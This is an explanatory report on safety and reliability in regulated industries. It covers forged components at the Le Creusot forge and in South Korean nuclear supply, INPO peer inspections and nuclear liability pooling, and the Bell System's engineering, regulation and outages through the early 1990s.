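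The remaining irregularity was in a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. In 2008 the forge had not followed the process described in the file it gave ASN. The difference was in how much of the steel ingot it cut away, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Steam generator at Fessenheim declared fit for service*. ASN approved the generator in 2012 without knowing this, and later said it would otherwise have refused. EDF shut the reactor down in June 2016, and ASN suspended the approval the next month. Framatome then made and tested full-scale replicas of the part. The steel proved strong enough, and ASN lifted the suspension in March 2018.

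### Rejecting a part that few companies can make

Framatome's *Le Creusot* calls the forge one of the "very few" plants in the world that can make the largest reactor components. The others include Japan Steel Works, Doosan in South Korea, and forges in China and Russia. Because there were so few suppliers, one forge's practices affected more than a third of France's reactors.

It is less clear that concentration hid the irregularities. Customers saw only the files they received, and would have had the same difficulty with ten forges to choose from. The irregularities also go back four decades before Areva bought the forge, so they did not begin with a vendor owning its supplier. Customers and ASN needed access to the original internal records, and somebody with a reason to compare them.

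The shortage of forges matters more once a buyer finds a bad part, because a replacement may take years and the buyer is tempted to prove that the existing part is good enough. ASN still kept Fessenheim 2 shut for 21 months, which shows that it could refuse a part from a supplier that was hard to replace. But refusing doubtful parts at all 21 reactors, rather than at one, would have put far more of France's electricity at risk.

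Framatome still depends on the site. It plans a new workshop that would double its forging capacity, according to France's public-debate commission, CNDP (2025). When inspectors visited in March 2026, they found the forging work under control and the records easy to trace. But ASNR's *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2026) notes that all the test laboratory's staff shared one login on the machine that measures the strength of steel. Operators typed in their names, which inspectors could check against a signed notebook. In its 2018 anti-fraud guidance, ASN had asked manufacturers to make each result attributable to the person who produced it. Framatome said it was working on a solution.

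### Forged test certificates in South Korea

In South Korea many suppliers were involved, and the industry was concentrated mainly on the buying side, where one state-controlled utility, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), runs all the reactors. In November 2012 KHNP disclosed that eight suppliers had forged some 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 components, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*. Those parts were not critical to safety.

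A more serious case followed in May 2013. Some control cables had failed a safety test at a Canadian laboratory, and an employee of the Korean testing firm that hired the laboratory had changed the result. The authorities stopped three reactors to replace the cables, and the government warned of power shortages. By October, prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former senior official of the utility (Reuters, 2013).

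Officials at KHNP were accused of telling the state-backed design company to ignore faked certificates. The testing firm's managers and investors included current and former employees of that design company or their relatives, according to a New York Times article that The Himalayan Voice (2013) reposted. In the same article, the industry ministry calls the nuclear sector "an increasingly closed community" with little outside oversight. The personal and financial ties between the people checking the parts and the people they were supposed to check explain the failure better than a shortage of suppliers does.

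Investigators found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more, or about 1% overall, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. At that rate, an auditor who compared 300 randomly chosen certificates with the laboratories' original results would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. The auditor would have had to get those results directly from the laboratories that ran the tests, because in the cable case the testing firm itself had altered the result.

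The problem continued after the reforms. In October 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reported that suppliers had delivered 718 fake bearings to four of KHNP's plants.

### New reactor companies

The main vendors of large reactors today are Russia's Rosatom, the Chinese state companies, Framatome, Westinghouse and KHNP. GE Vernova Hitachi is selling a smaller boiling water reactor. Dozens of newer entities, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, now want to build reactors in the United States. Most have never built one, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

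Many of these companies plan to own and operate their plants. The designer would then learn directly about a stuck valve, and a warning like Dunn's could not get lost between vendor and utility. But a company with two or three reactors would see few such events, and it might learn little from another company whose reactors use a different coolant or fuel. Smaller reactors may also need smaller forgings, which more workshops can make, so a buyer could reject a bad part more easily.

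New reactor companies have been slow to join the industry's existing channels for sharing warnings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, has 11 vendors in its supplier programme, including Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi, TerraPower and X-energy. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined the supplier programme by April 2026. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join within the year, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, which its chairman has justified by saying the industry has a strong safety culture.

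## Nuclear operators inspecting one another after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the neighbours. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup at $1 billion in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). State regulators also would not let the company earn a return on the plant's other, undamaged reactor until it restarted in October 1985.

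The accident also hurt other utilities, because the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for a time and ordered expensive changes at plants already running. Utility executives feared that another accident at any company could close all of their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described the companies as "hostages of each other", the title of his 1994 book about INPO.

Suppose a utility owns two of 70 reactors, all equally likely to have an accident, and one accident anywhere would close them all. Then 97% of the danger to its nuclear business comes from reactors it does not control. Perfecting its own two would remove only the other 3%, so it needs a way to make other utilities' reactors safer.

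The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, without federal direction, to inspect one another's plants. The Kemeny Commission noted that the new institute could be suitable for setting standards and evaluating plants, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

### What happens in a peer evaluation

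INPO has about 300 staff, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) is an interview with one of its senior executives about how it works. Every plant regularly sends INPO the same kinds of data, from the condition of individual components to the number of unplanned events. INPO uses this to sort plants into four levels of attention. Just under 70% of plants were at the lowest level in January 2026, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

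About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches control-room crews and maintenance work, interviews employees and reads records. A supervisor who does the same job elsewhere can often tell whether a crew is following a procedure or just signing the form. The visiting utility staff also take ideas back to their own plants.

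When the team finds a serious weakness, INPO records it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to correct it. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade, with 1 as the best. It does not publish the grades, but Rees describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed chief executives each utility's grade by name. Executives whose utilities had poor grades had to sit among peers whose businesses their plants endangered.

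A poor evaluation can also affect a utility's insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating it after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by the utilities it insures, sells this cover. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

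INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. The NRC can, and GAO, Congress's auditor, lists licensing, inspections and civil penalties among the NRC's powers. INPO's accreditation of training programmes does have legal weight, because NRC rules require utilities to have approved programmes. A panel of five people, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides every six years whether to renew each programme's accreditation. The NRC reviews the process annually.

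### Changing the management at Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much influence it had over a member and how much that influence depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years and raised its problems with senior executives, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

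INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan and found it inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that its senior management had failed as well as the operators. Within months the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. The plant began to restart in 1989.

Peer pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant, when Philadelphia Electric needed to convince both the regulator and the rest of the industry that it had changed. But INPO judged the company's executives as well as its operators, while the NRC usually does not assess corporate performance.

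### Paying for another company's accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must also help pay for damage caused by an accident at another company's plant. Congress passed the law in 1957 to limit the industry's liability and guarantee some money for victims.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners split the excess equally across 95 reactors, paying up to $158 million for each. One of the 95, at San Onofre in California, has closed but remains in the pool. If the money might still run out, a 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total available to about $16.3 billion.

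| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47.4 million | nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | about $3.7 billion |

In the $5 billion case, a company with twenty reactors would owe about $950 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the owners would take two years to pay in the $5 billion case and almost seven in the $20 billion case.

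No accident has yet drawn on the shared pool, because the claims from Three Mile Island were well within the private insurance. Critics of the act call the limit a subsidy, since a severe accident could cost much more. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for an accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

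The pool gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety, but probably not the main one. If a core accident causing $5 billion of damage happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected cost would be about $450,000 a year for each reactor, less than half the $1.1 million average premium for private insurance at a single-reactor site. Losing the right to operate would be much worse, because a 1,000 MW reactor running 90% of the time sells about $315 million of electricity a year at $40 per megawatt-hour, almost twice the highest possible assessment.

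Charging every owner equally also weakens the incentive to make one's own reactor safer. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how soon a utility would install new safety equipment whose price was expected to fall. A utility facing a $65 million assessment waited 3.6 years, but only 1.7 years if installing the equipment cut its assessment by 30%. The exact times depend on their assumptions, including that utilities could not pass the assessment on to customers. Private insurers already varied premiums with safety performance, giving discounts of up to 20% and surcharges of up to 30%.

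### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors have run much more steadily since INPO began. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns (scrams) per 7,000 hours of operation. By the early 1990s it had between one and two, and a typical reactor now has none in most years. The capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, averaged about 56% in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. It has usually been above 90% since then.

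A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on these results. According to Camacho, it found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when the work was aimed at safety.

INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better emergency procedures, control-room displays and operator training while INPO was starting its evaluations. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison. A model can estimate what would have happened without INPO, but the estimate depends on how the model accounts for everything else that changed.

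The timing does not settle the question either. Most of the fall in scrams came in the 1980s, which fits an effect from INPO, the NRC or both. Capacity factors rose most in the 1990s. INPO was already well established by then, but wholesale electricity markets were opening and larger companies were starting to buy plants. Utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid scrams. INPO's Jeff Place says recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million.

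INPO now tracks what it calls consequential events, which it regards as precursors to more serious ones. In 2020 it set out to halve them within ten years, and Place says the industry has beaten the target every year. Such a decline would be more direct evidence about safety than capacity factors, but INPO chooses which events to count, and outsiders cannot check the underlying reports.

### The hole in the vessel head at Davis-Besse

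Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, came close to a much worse accident in 2002. That March, workers repairing a cracked control-rod tube found a cavity about the size of a football in the head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water.

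The tube was made of the alloy that had cracked at Bugey in France in 1991, so the industry had known about the danger for a decade. At Davis-Besse, acid deposits had built up on the vessel head over several years, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the containment building. Many engineers believed the acid would dry into harmless crystals on such hot metal. INPO's teams had visited during those years, but the leak continued. Inspectors from other plants are good at noticing departures from normal practice, but they may miss a danger when they and their colleagues make the same assumption as the plant's staff.

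The NRC did not catch it in time either. In August 2001, after finding cracks at other plants, it asked owners of susceptible reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the plant's next refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close it, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision.

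Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. INPO issued its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) eight months after the plant restarted. But the warning signs at the plant, such as rust, had been visible, so better principles would help only if someone investigated what was causing them.

### The case for and against secret grades

INPO argues for confidentiality because managers who fear publicity may tell the visiting team less. Airlines that pool their safety data make much the same argument. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a group founded by Ralph Nader had requested. The court reasoned that releasing information a company had provided voluntarily could discourage it from providing more.

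Critics object that people who live near a plant cannot learn how INPO rates it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with poor grades later had more serious events, which would be the most useful test of the evaluations. Executives can also easily ignore a confidential warning, as Philadelphia Electric's did for years. INPO could still allow an outside check by sharing grades privately with independent researchers.

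### What made peer inspection work

Peer inspection needs several operators, because the inspectors have to come from other operators. In 1979 dozens of American utilities were running or building reactors. France's EDF has no domestic peers, so it must find peer inspectors abroad.

Nuclear operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. WANO began its own peer reviews in 1991, building on the experience of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, but before the 2011 accident WANO's reviews focused on how well operators ran their plants and did not closely examine whether a plant's design could withstand a disaster like the tsunami. WANO later added design and emergency preparedness to its reviews. Regulators in its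 member countries also differ greatly in strength, so a poor review does not carry the same threat everywhere.

American utilities had little to lose by helping one another, because most had a regional monopoly and a better-run plant in the next state took none of their customers. Such monopolies may help cooperation without being essential to it. Many plants have since moved into competitive wholesale markets, yet their owners stayed in INPO, and airlines share safety data while competing for the same passengers. It probably matters more that utilities do not sell reactor designs, so they could describe a bad valve without revealing the design of their own product.

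Their shared reputation gave utilities a reason to participate, and the insurer and the NRC could penalize those that stayed out or ignored the results. The evidence is strongest for the NRC's influence, because years of private criticism at Peach Bottom achieved little before the NRC acted. A frightened industry might still have founded INPO under a weaker regulator, but the worst-run member would have found INPO easier to ignore.

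### New companies outside the system

The companies now developing small reactors do not meet all of these conditions. By April 2026 only one of the nine in the Energy Department's pilot programme had joined INPO's supplier programme. Of the rest, Deep Fission and Last Energy told Camacho they might join, Radiant and Terrestrial Energy gave no clear answer, and Antares and Valar Atomics did not reply.

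Other new companies were less reluctant. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven of them and was in early talks with five more. In July 2026 TerraPower, which is building a 345 MW plant in Wyoming, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. It was already in the supplier programme but was not part of the pilot programme.

Start-ups have reasons to hesitate that the old utilities did not. They compete for investors and customers, and their main asset is often a design they want to keep secret, so INPO is offering confidentiality agreements. INPO also developed its standards around large reactors with hundreds of staff. Aalo has said it wants to know how the NRC will oversee very small reactors before it commits.

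The liability pool does not tie the smallest reactors to the rest of the industry either, because it covers only reactors of at least 100 MW. TerraPower's plant would be large enough to join, but many of the new designs would not. Owners of smaller reactors need between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Owners of small and large reactors would owe nothing for each other's accidents, though an accident at a small reactor could still turn the public against all of them.

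Some of the newcomers are already running test reactors. Antares reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 4 June 2026, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. Valar and Deployable Energy followed within weeks, and NRIC's *Fourth advanced US reactor achieves criticality at INL, surpassing White House goal* reports that Aalo reached criticality on 4 July. By November, five designs had reached criticality, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). Many of these test reactors run at little or no power, so an accident would release far less radioactive material than one at a commercial plant.

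The Energy Department, rather than the NRC, authorises the pilot reactors, and in January INPO had not decided what part it would play. But on 22 October the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use data from reactors demonstrated for the Energy Department or the military (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). A start-up could therefore enter the commercial market with useful technical results but little experience of having outside inspectors judge how its staff work.

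Holtec's difficulties at the Palisades plant in Michigan show why that experience matters. The company makes nuclear equipment and had never operated a power plant before it set out to restart this one. In October 2026 the NRC warned it that employees might be afraid to raise safety concerns, according to UA.News' *US regulator warns Holtec over problems at Palisades nuclear plant*, which cites Ars Technica. Nine of 15 candidates had also failed the initial reactor operator exam. Holtec's small-reactor business was already in INPO's supplier programme, so membership alone does not make a company a good operator.

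NRC staff have proposed cutting routine inspection hours at each plant by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). In *The Nuclear Opportunity has Arrived and it's Bigger than Texas* (2026), the agency's chairman, Nieh, describes a "new NRC" that speeds up the safe deployment of reactors. He has called INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the NRC's. Well-run plants may need fewer government visits, but INPO's influence over badly run plants has depended partly on the NRC's willingness to close them. If the NRC relies on INPO as a reason to reduce its own oversight, a utility that ignores INPO will have less to fear.

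## Regulated profit and reliable telephones in the Bell System

Most of the utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies, and state commissions decided how much profit they could make. The Bell System worked under similar rules nationally and had a reputation for telephones that almost always worked. The rules may have helped make them reliable, because they let AT&T earn a return on the money it invested in equipment, so even a spare processor that did nothing until another one failed could add to its profits.

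### One owner for the whole network

Because AT&T owned Bell Labs, the equipment maker Western Electric and most of the local telephone companies, it could plan the reliability of a whole call. By 1980 Bell engineers wanted equipment faults to cut off no more than 15 of every 10,000 long-distance calls. They divided this allowance among the parts of a typical connection: 1.25 for each of the four switches, 3 for each of the three lines between them, and 0.5 for each of the two customers' lines.

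Common ownership also helped in emergencies. In February 1975, a fire in a Manhattan exchange cut off about 170,000 telephones. Western Electric sent an electronic switch meant for another exchange, and crews reactivated an old exchange that was due to be scrapped. New York Telephone, AT&T's local company, restored service in about three weeks.

### How regulators set profits

State commissions controlled the price of local calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled the price of calls between states. Both used rate-of-return regulation. A commission first estimated how much money a company needed to collect in a year:

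revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the company's investment in equipment and buildings, minus the depreciation already charged to customers. The commission approved prices that it expected to cover wages and other operating costs, plus a profit on the rate base. The company earned no profit on the operating costs themselves. The rate base was very large. The FCC reported that at the end of 1969, the telephone companies under its full supervision, about 90% of the industry, owned plant that had cost $53.7 billion.

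Suppose a company buys $100 million of redundant equipment. The commission allows a return of 10%, but investors would have supplied the money for 8%. In the first year customers pay a return of $10 million, on top of depreciation and taxes. That is $2 million more than investors needed, and shareholders gain it at the customers' expense. If the company had hired more repair crews instead, customers would have repaid the wages and shareholders would have gained nothing. The calculation assumes that the commission accepts the equipment as necessary and that customers keep buying at the higher price.

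### The Averch-Johnson result

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, turned this incentive into a general theory and applied it to the telephone industry. Their firm uses capital *K*, which costs *r* per dollar, and labour *L*, which costs a wage *w*. It earns revenue *R* and chooses *K* and *L* to maximise its profit, *R* − *wL* − *rK*. The regulator requires that

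*R* − *wL* ≤ *sK*,

where *s* is the allowed return. The result holds when *s* is higher than *r* but lower than the return an unregulated monopoly would earn. The firm's best choice then satisfies two conditions:

*R*<sub>L</sub> = *w* and *R*<sub>K</sub> = *r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ).

Here *R*<sub>L</sub> and *R*<sub>K</sub> are the extra revenue from one more unit of labour or capital, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit binds. The firm hires workers until the last one brings in just enough to cover the wage. But it keeps buying capital even when an extra unit brings in less than it costs, because more capital raises the profit it is allowed to keep. It therefore uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require.

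Lowering the allowed return towards the cost of capital makes the distortion worse, according to *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of economics lecture notes. Suppose a firm with *K* billion dollars of capital can earn (12 − *K*)% more than its cost of capital. Without regulation it would choose $6 billion, which gives the largest total profit. If the regulator caps that margin at 2%, the firm expands to $10 billion, and at 1% it expands to $11 billion. If the cap is zero, the firm makes no extra profit whatever it does and has no reason to keep its costs down.

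The lecture notes add that a firm might buy useless equipment just to enlarge its rate base. But in the basic model, the firm would prefer equipment that carries calls, because it enlarges the rate base equally well and also brings in revenue. The theory therefore explains generous spare capacity better than it explains pure waste.

Economists disagree about how large the effect was. Regulators could refuse to pay for unnecessary equipment. They also took months or years to change prices, during which a company kept any savings it made. The lecture notes describe the evidence as broadly suggestive of too much capital, but plants differ so much that they are hard to compare. In telephony, the cheapest technology also needed a lot of capital, since automatic switches replaced human operators.

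### How Bell engineered reliability

Bell's engineers had systematic methods for quality long before Averch and Johnson wrote. In 1924 Walter Shewhart of Western Electric drew the first control chart, which helps a factory tell a real change in its output from chance variation. Suppose 2% of relays are normally defective and an inspector tests 400 a day. On average 8 will be defective, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8. Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations from the average, so an engineer would look for a cause only if the inspector found at least 17 defective relays in a day. The chart also discouraged managers from adjusting a machine that was working normally.

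Electronic switches needed further protection, because one computer controlled the calls for a whole exchange. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) explains how Bell Labs duplicated every essential unit of its first large model, the No. 1 ESS, which entered service in 1965. Two processors ran the same instructions in step, and circuits compared their results every 5.5 millionths of a second. If the results differed, a program identified the faulty half, took the suspect unit out of service and ran tests to find the bad circuit board.

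If a processor runs for an average of *U* hours between failures and takes an average of *D* hours to repair, both processors in a pair will be down at once about every *U*²/(2*D*) hours. A processor that fails every 1,000 hours would stop a single-processor exchange about every six weeks. Adding a second processor, with four-hour repairs, would extend that to about 14 years. Halving the repair time would double the interval again, so Bell worked hard on diagnosis. In a trial switch at Morris, Illinois, engineers deliberately introduced more than 50,000 faults and recorded the test results each one produced. Technicians could then look up their own results in a printed dictionary to find the likely faulty boards.

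Toy writes that cost was secondary in the design of the No. 1 processor because the processor was a small part of the whole system's cost. For the smaller No. 2 ESS, where cost mattered more, Bell Labs used fewer comparison circuits and simpler protection against memory errors. A company that cared only about enlarging its rate base would have had little reason to make those savings.

AT&T expected each switch to be out of action for no more than two hours in 40 years, according to Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That is three minutes a year, or an availability of about 99.9994%. The No. 4 ESS, a long-distance switch, missed the target in its early years. At the beginning of 1980, these switches were failing to process calls for the equivalent of 9.9 hours in 40 years, or about 15 minutes a year.

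Customers noticed less of this than you would expect from the figure. More than half the lost time fell between midnight and 8 a.m., when technicians did their riskiest work. Calls already in progress usually continued, and other switches could often carry new ones. The No. 4 switches cut off 0.18 calls in every 10,000, well below the allowed 1.25.

Duplication had made broken hardware a minor cause of failure. Toy attributes only 20% of processor downtime to hardware, 15% to software errors, 30% to staff mistakes and 35% to faults in the system's recovery procedures. A second processor running the same program gave little protection against the other causes.

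### New York's telephone crisis

In 1969 New York's telephone service began to break down. Time magazine reports that the advertising agency Benton & Bowles bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to list 801 employees whom callers could not reach. The agency had moved into an area served by the city's first fully computerised exchange, which could not handle its 10,000 calls a day. Two exchanges used by Wall Street brokers were also overloaded.

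New York Telephone had held down investment and maintenance in 1968 because it expected the economy to slow. Instead demand surged, and a strike made matters worse. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* also blames unforeseen demand and reduced maintenance. The company then raised its annual maintenance budget from $293 million to $343 million and began installing 33,000 telephones a month in the New York area, up from 20,000 in 1967. Its customers could complain and demand refunds, but they could not switch to another local telephone company.

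The crisis fits poorly with the Averch-Johnson theory, which implies that the company profited from every extra dollar of investment. In fact, it had invested too little. Rising interest rates may explain part of this. If raising new capital cost as much as regulators allowed the company to earn on it, expansion would have brought shareholders no extra profit. Prices could also be slow to change. According to a court report on Leagle, New York Telephone asked for an extra $175 million a year in March 1969, and the state commission did not grant an interim increase of $136 million until February 1970.

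That same winter, AT&T filed to cut long-distance charges by $150 million after the FCC reviewed its interstate earnings. Federal and state regulators were both watching Bell's earnings, but neither had made sure New York would have enough exchanges.

### Keeping other companies' devices off the network

AT&T's terms of service prohibited customers from attaching equipment the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that it could not guarantee good service if customers connected outside devices to its lines. The risk was partly real, because a badly designed device could put a dangerous voltage on a line or send a signal strong enough to interfere with other calls.

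But AT&T applied the rule to devices that posed no such risk. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear, and it had no electrical connection to the network. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, saying the cup made speech harder to understand. A federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year, reasoning that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that benefited them and did not harm the public.

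The Carterfone linked a two-way radio to the telephone network. A user placed an ordinary handset in its cradle, and sound passed between the two, again without an electrical connection. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban such devices unless they harmed the network. AT&T then required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective unit supplied by Bell. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards, and any manufacturer whose equipment met them could register it for direct connection.

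Customers could then buy telephones, answering machines and modems from many companies. Kuhn's later study of large outages has no category for damage by customers' equipment. It would not include a device that spoiled service for only a few neighbours, but it does not support the fear that outside equipment would bring down exchanges. A published standard protected the network without making AT&T the only supplier.

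The ban slowed innovation, and Bell was also slow to replace its own equipment. It began developing electronic switching in 1953 but did not put the No. 1 ESS into commercial service until 1965. Regulators spread the cost of switches over decades, which gave companies little reason to retire old ones early. But caution helped reliability somewhat, because the first No. 1 switches had many outages and engineers could correct the faults before most customers depended on the new design.

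### The crash of 15 January 1990

Under a settlement with the Justice Department, AT&T gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network, which now competed with companies such as MCI and Sprint. Six years later, a single programming error disabled much of that network for nine hours. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reposts AT&T's account of how the failure spread.

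1. At about 2:30 p.m. a No. 4 switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and it told the switches connected to it to send no more until it was ready.
2. When the switch recovered, it began sending out new calls. These told a processor in each connected switch that New York was working again, and the processor began updating its records.
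3. If two of these calls arrived within a hundredth of a second during the update, the error caused the processor to damage some of its data. The processor then shut down to restart.
4. Its duplicate took over, but it ran the same program. Another closely spaced pair of calls could shut it down as well, which cut the switch off from the network that carried signals between switches.
5. As switches recovered and began sending calls again, they triggered the same failure in others.

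The error was a misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code early. AT&T had introduced it a month earlier in an update meant to help switches reach a backup signalling network more quickly. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, quotes a trade magazine's report that the software was in all 114 of the company's No. 4 switches. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, almost half the calls placed through AT&T failed, and the company lost more than $60 million from unconnected calls.

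Engineers stabilised the network by reducing the signalling traffic that kept triggering the error. The next day they restored the previous program on every switch, as airlines later restored an earlier version of the A320's flight-control software. Having several long-distance companies limited the damage, because customers who knew the right access code could call through MCI or Sprint.

AT&T had tested the update in its laboratories, but the tests did not reproduce this combination of events. Bell used to put new software into a few switches first and wait before installing it elsewhere. That would have limited the number of switches at risk, but the error took a month to appear even with the software in all 114, so a short trial could easily have missed it.

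### The outages of 1991

Several more large failures followed in 1991. The course notes *Reliability* list these among others:

| Date | Place | Fault | Homes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | New York area | cut fibre-optic cable | 6 million |
| 10 June | California | signalling | 2 million |
| 26 June | Baltimore and four states | signalling | 10 million |
| 26 June | California | signalling | 3 million |
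| 2 July | Pennsylvania | signalling | 1 million |
| 17 September | New York area | power supply | 2 million |

The signalling failures struck local telephone companies on opposite sides of the country. The break-up of AT&T had given these companies separate owners, but they used the same design because they had bought their signalling computers from one manufacturer, DSC Communications. DSC later traced the trouble to a small software change that it had not fully tested.

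Some of the failures endangered people. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the January cable cut disrupted air traffic and trading on New York's commodity exchanges. In September, AT&T staff did not notice that equipment in a Manhattan building was running on batteries until the batteries ran down. Air traffic controllers lost communications, and flights stopped at three airports. An FAA official told the newspaper that losing communications automatically created a safety issue.

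Two FCC commissioners were among the stranded passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*. Some officials blamed competition and lighter regulation for the failure. Starting in 1992, the FCC required telephone companies to report every outage affecting more than 30,000 customers.

### What caused the failures

Kuhn used the new reports to study outages from April 1992 to March 1994. He measured outages in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. The table shows percentages calculated from his figures.

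| Cause | Outages | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 44% |
| Natural events | 32 | 18% |
| Mistakes by outsiders, such as cutting a cable | 73 | 14% |
| Mistakes by company staff | 77 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 7% |
| Software errors | 44 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% |

The share for overloads is too high because the reports counted every customer of an overloaded exchange, including those not trying to make a call. The low share for software is more surprising because the network depended so heavily on software. Kuhn points out that about half the software in a telephone switch detected and corrected errors. Staff also watched the switches around the clock and could often end an outage by restarting a switch.

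He also credits what he calls loose coupling. When one switch fails, others can usually send calls by another route, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. By contrast, a brief failure in a flight-control computer can destroy the aircraft.

Kuhn's result depends heavily on the two years he studied. If the 1990 crash had counted as 50 million customers losing service for nine hours, it would have added 27 billion customer-minutes, compared with about 17 billion for all the outages in his table. Another such failure in those two years would have made software the largest cause by far.

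Kuhn puts the network's availability above 99.999%, but his totals suggest a lower figure. The United States had roughly 150 million telephone lines at the time, so the loss of 17 billion customer-minutes in two years comes to about 57 minutes per line per year, or about 99.99% availability. Excluding overloads, the loss is about 32 minutes. He may have calculated availability differently. Either availability figure is much better than the 99.93% objective that the local companies' research organisation set for local networks, which would allow about six hours of lost service a year.

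### Monopoly, the profit rule or engineering

Rate-of-return regulation made reliability easier to afford, because customers paid for spare equipment and no competitor could undercut a company by leaving it out. But New York Telephone was regulated this way when its service collapsed. So was the owner of Three Mile Island, where training and the handling of warnings were poor. A company earned its return by owning equipment, whether or not the equipment was in the right place or the staff could run it well.

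Because Bell was a monopoly, it had a single authority over the network's design and a central record of its failures. AT&T built some of the network's spare capacity because the federal government asked for extra routes that would survive a disaster or an attack, not because of its monopoly. The monopoly also allowed poor service to persist, as it did in New York, and let AT&T keep harmless devices off the network in the name of reliability.

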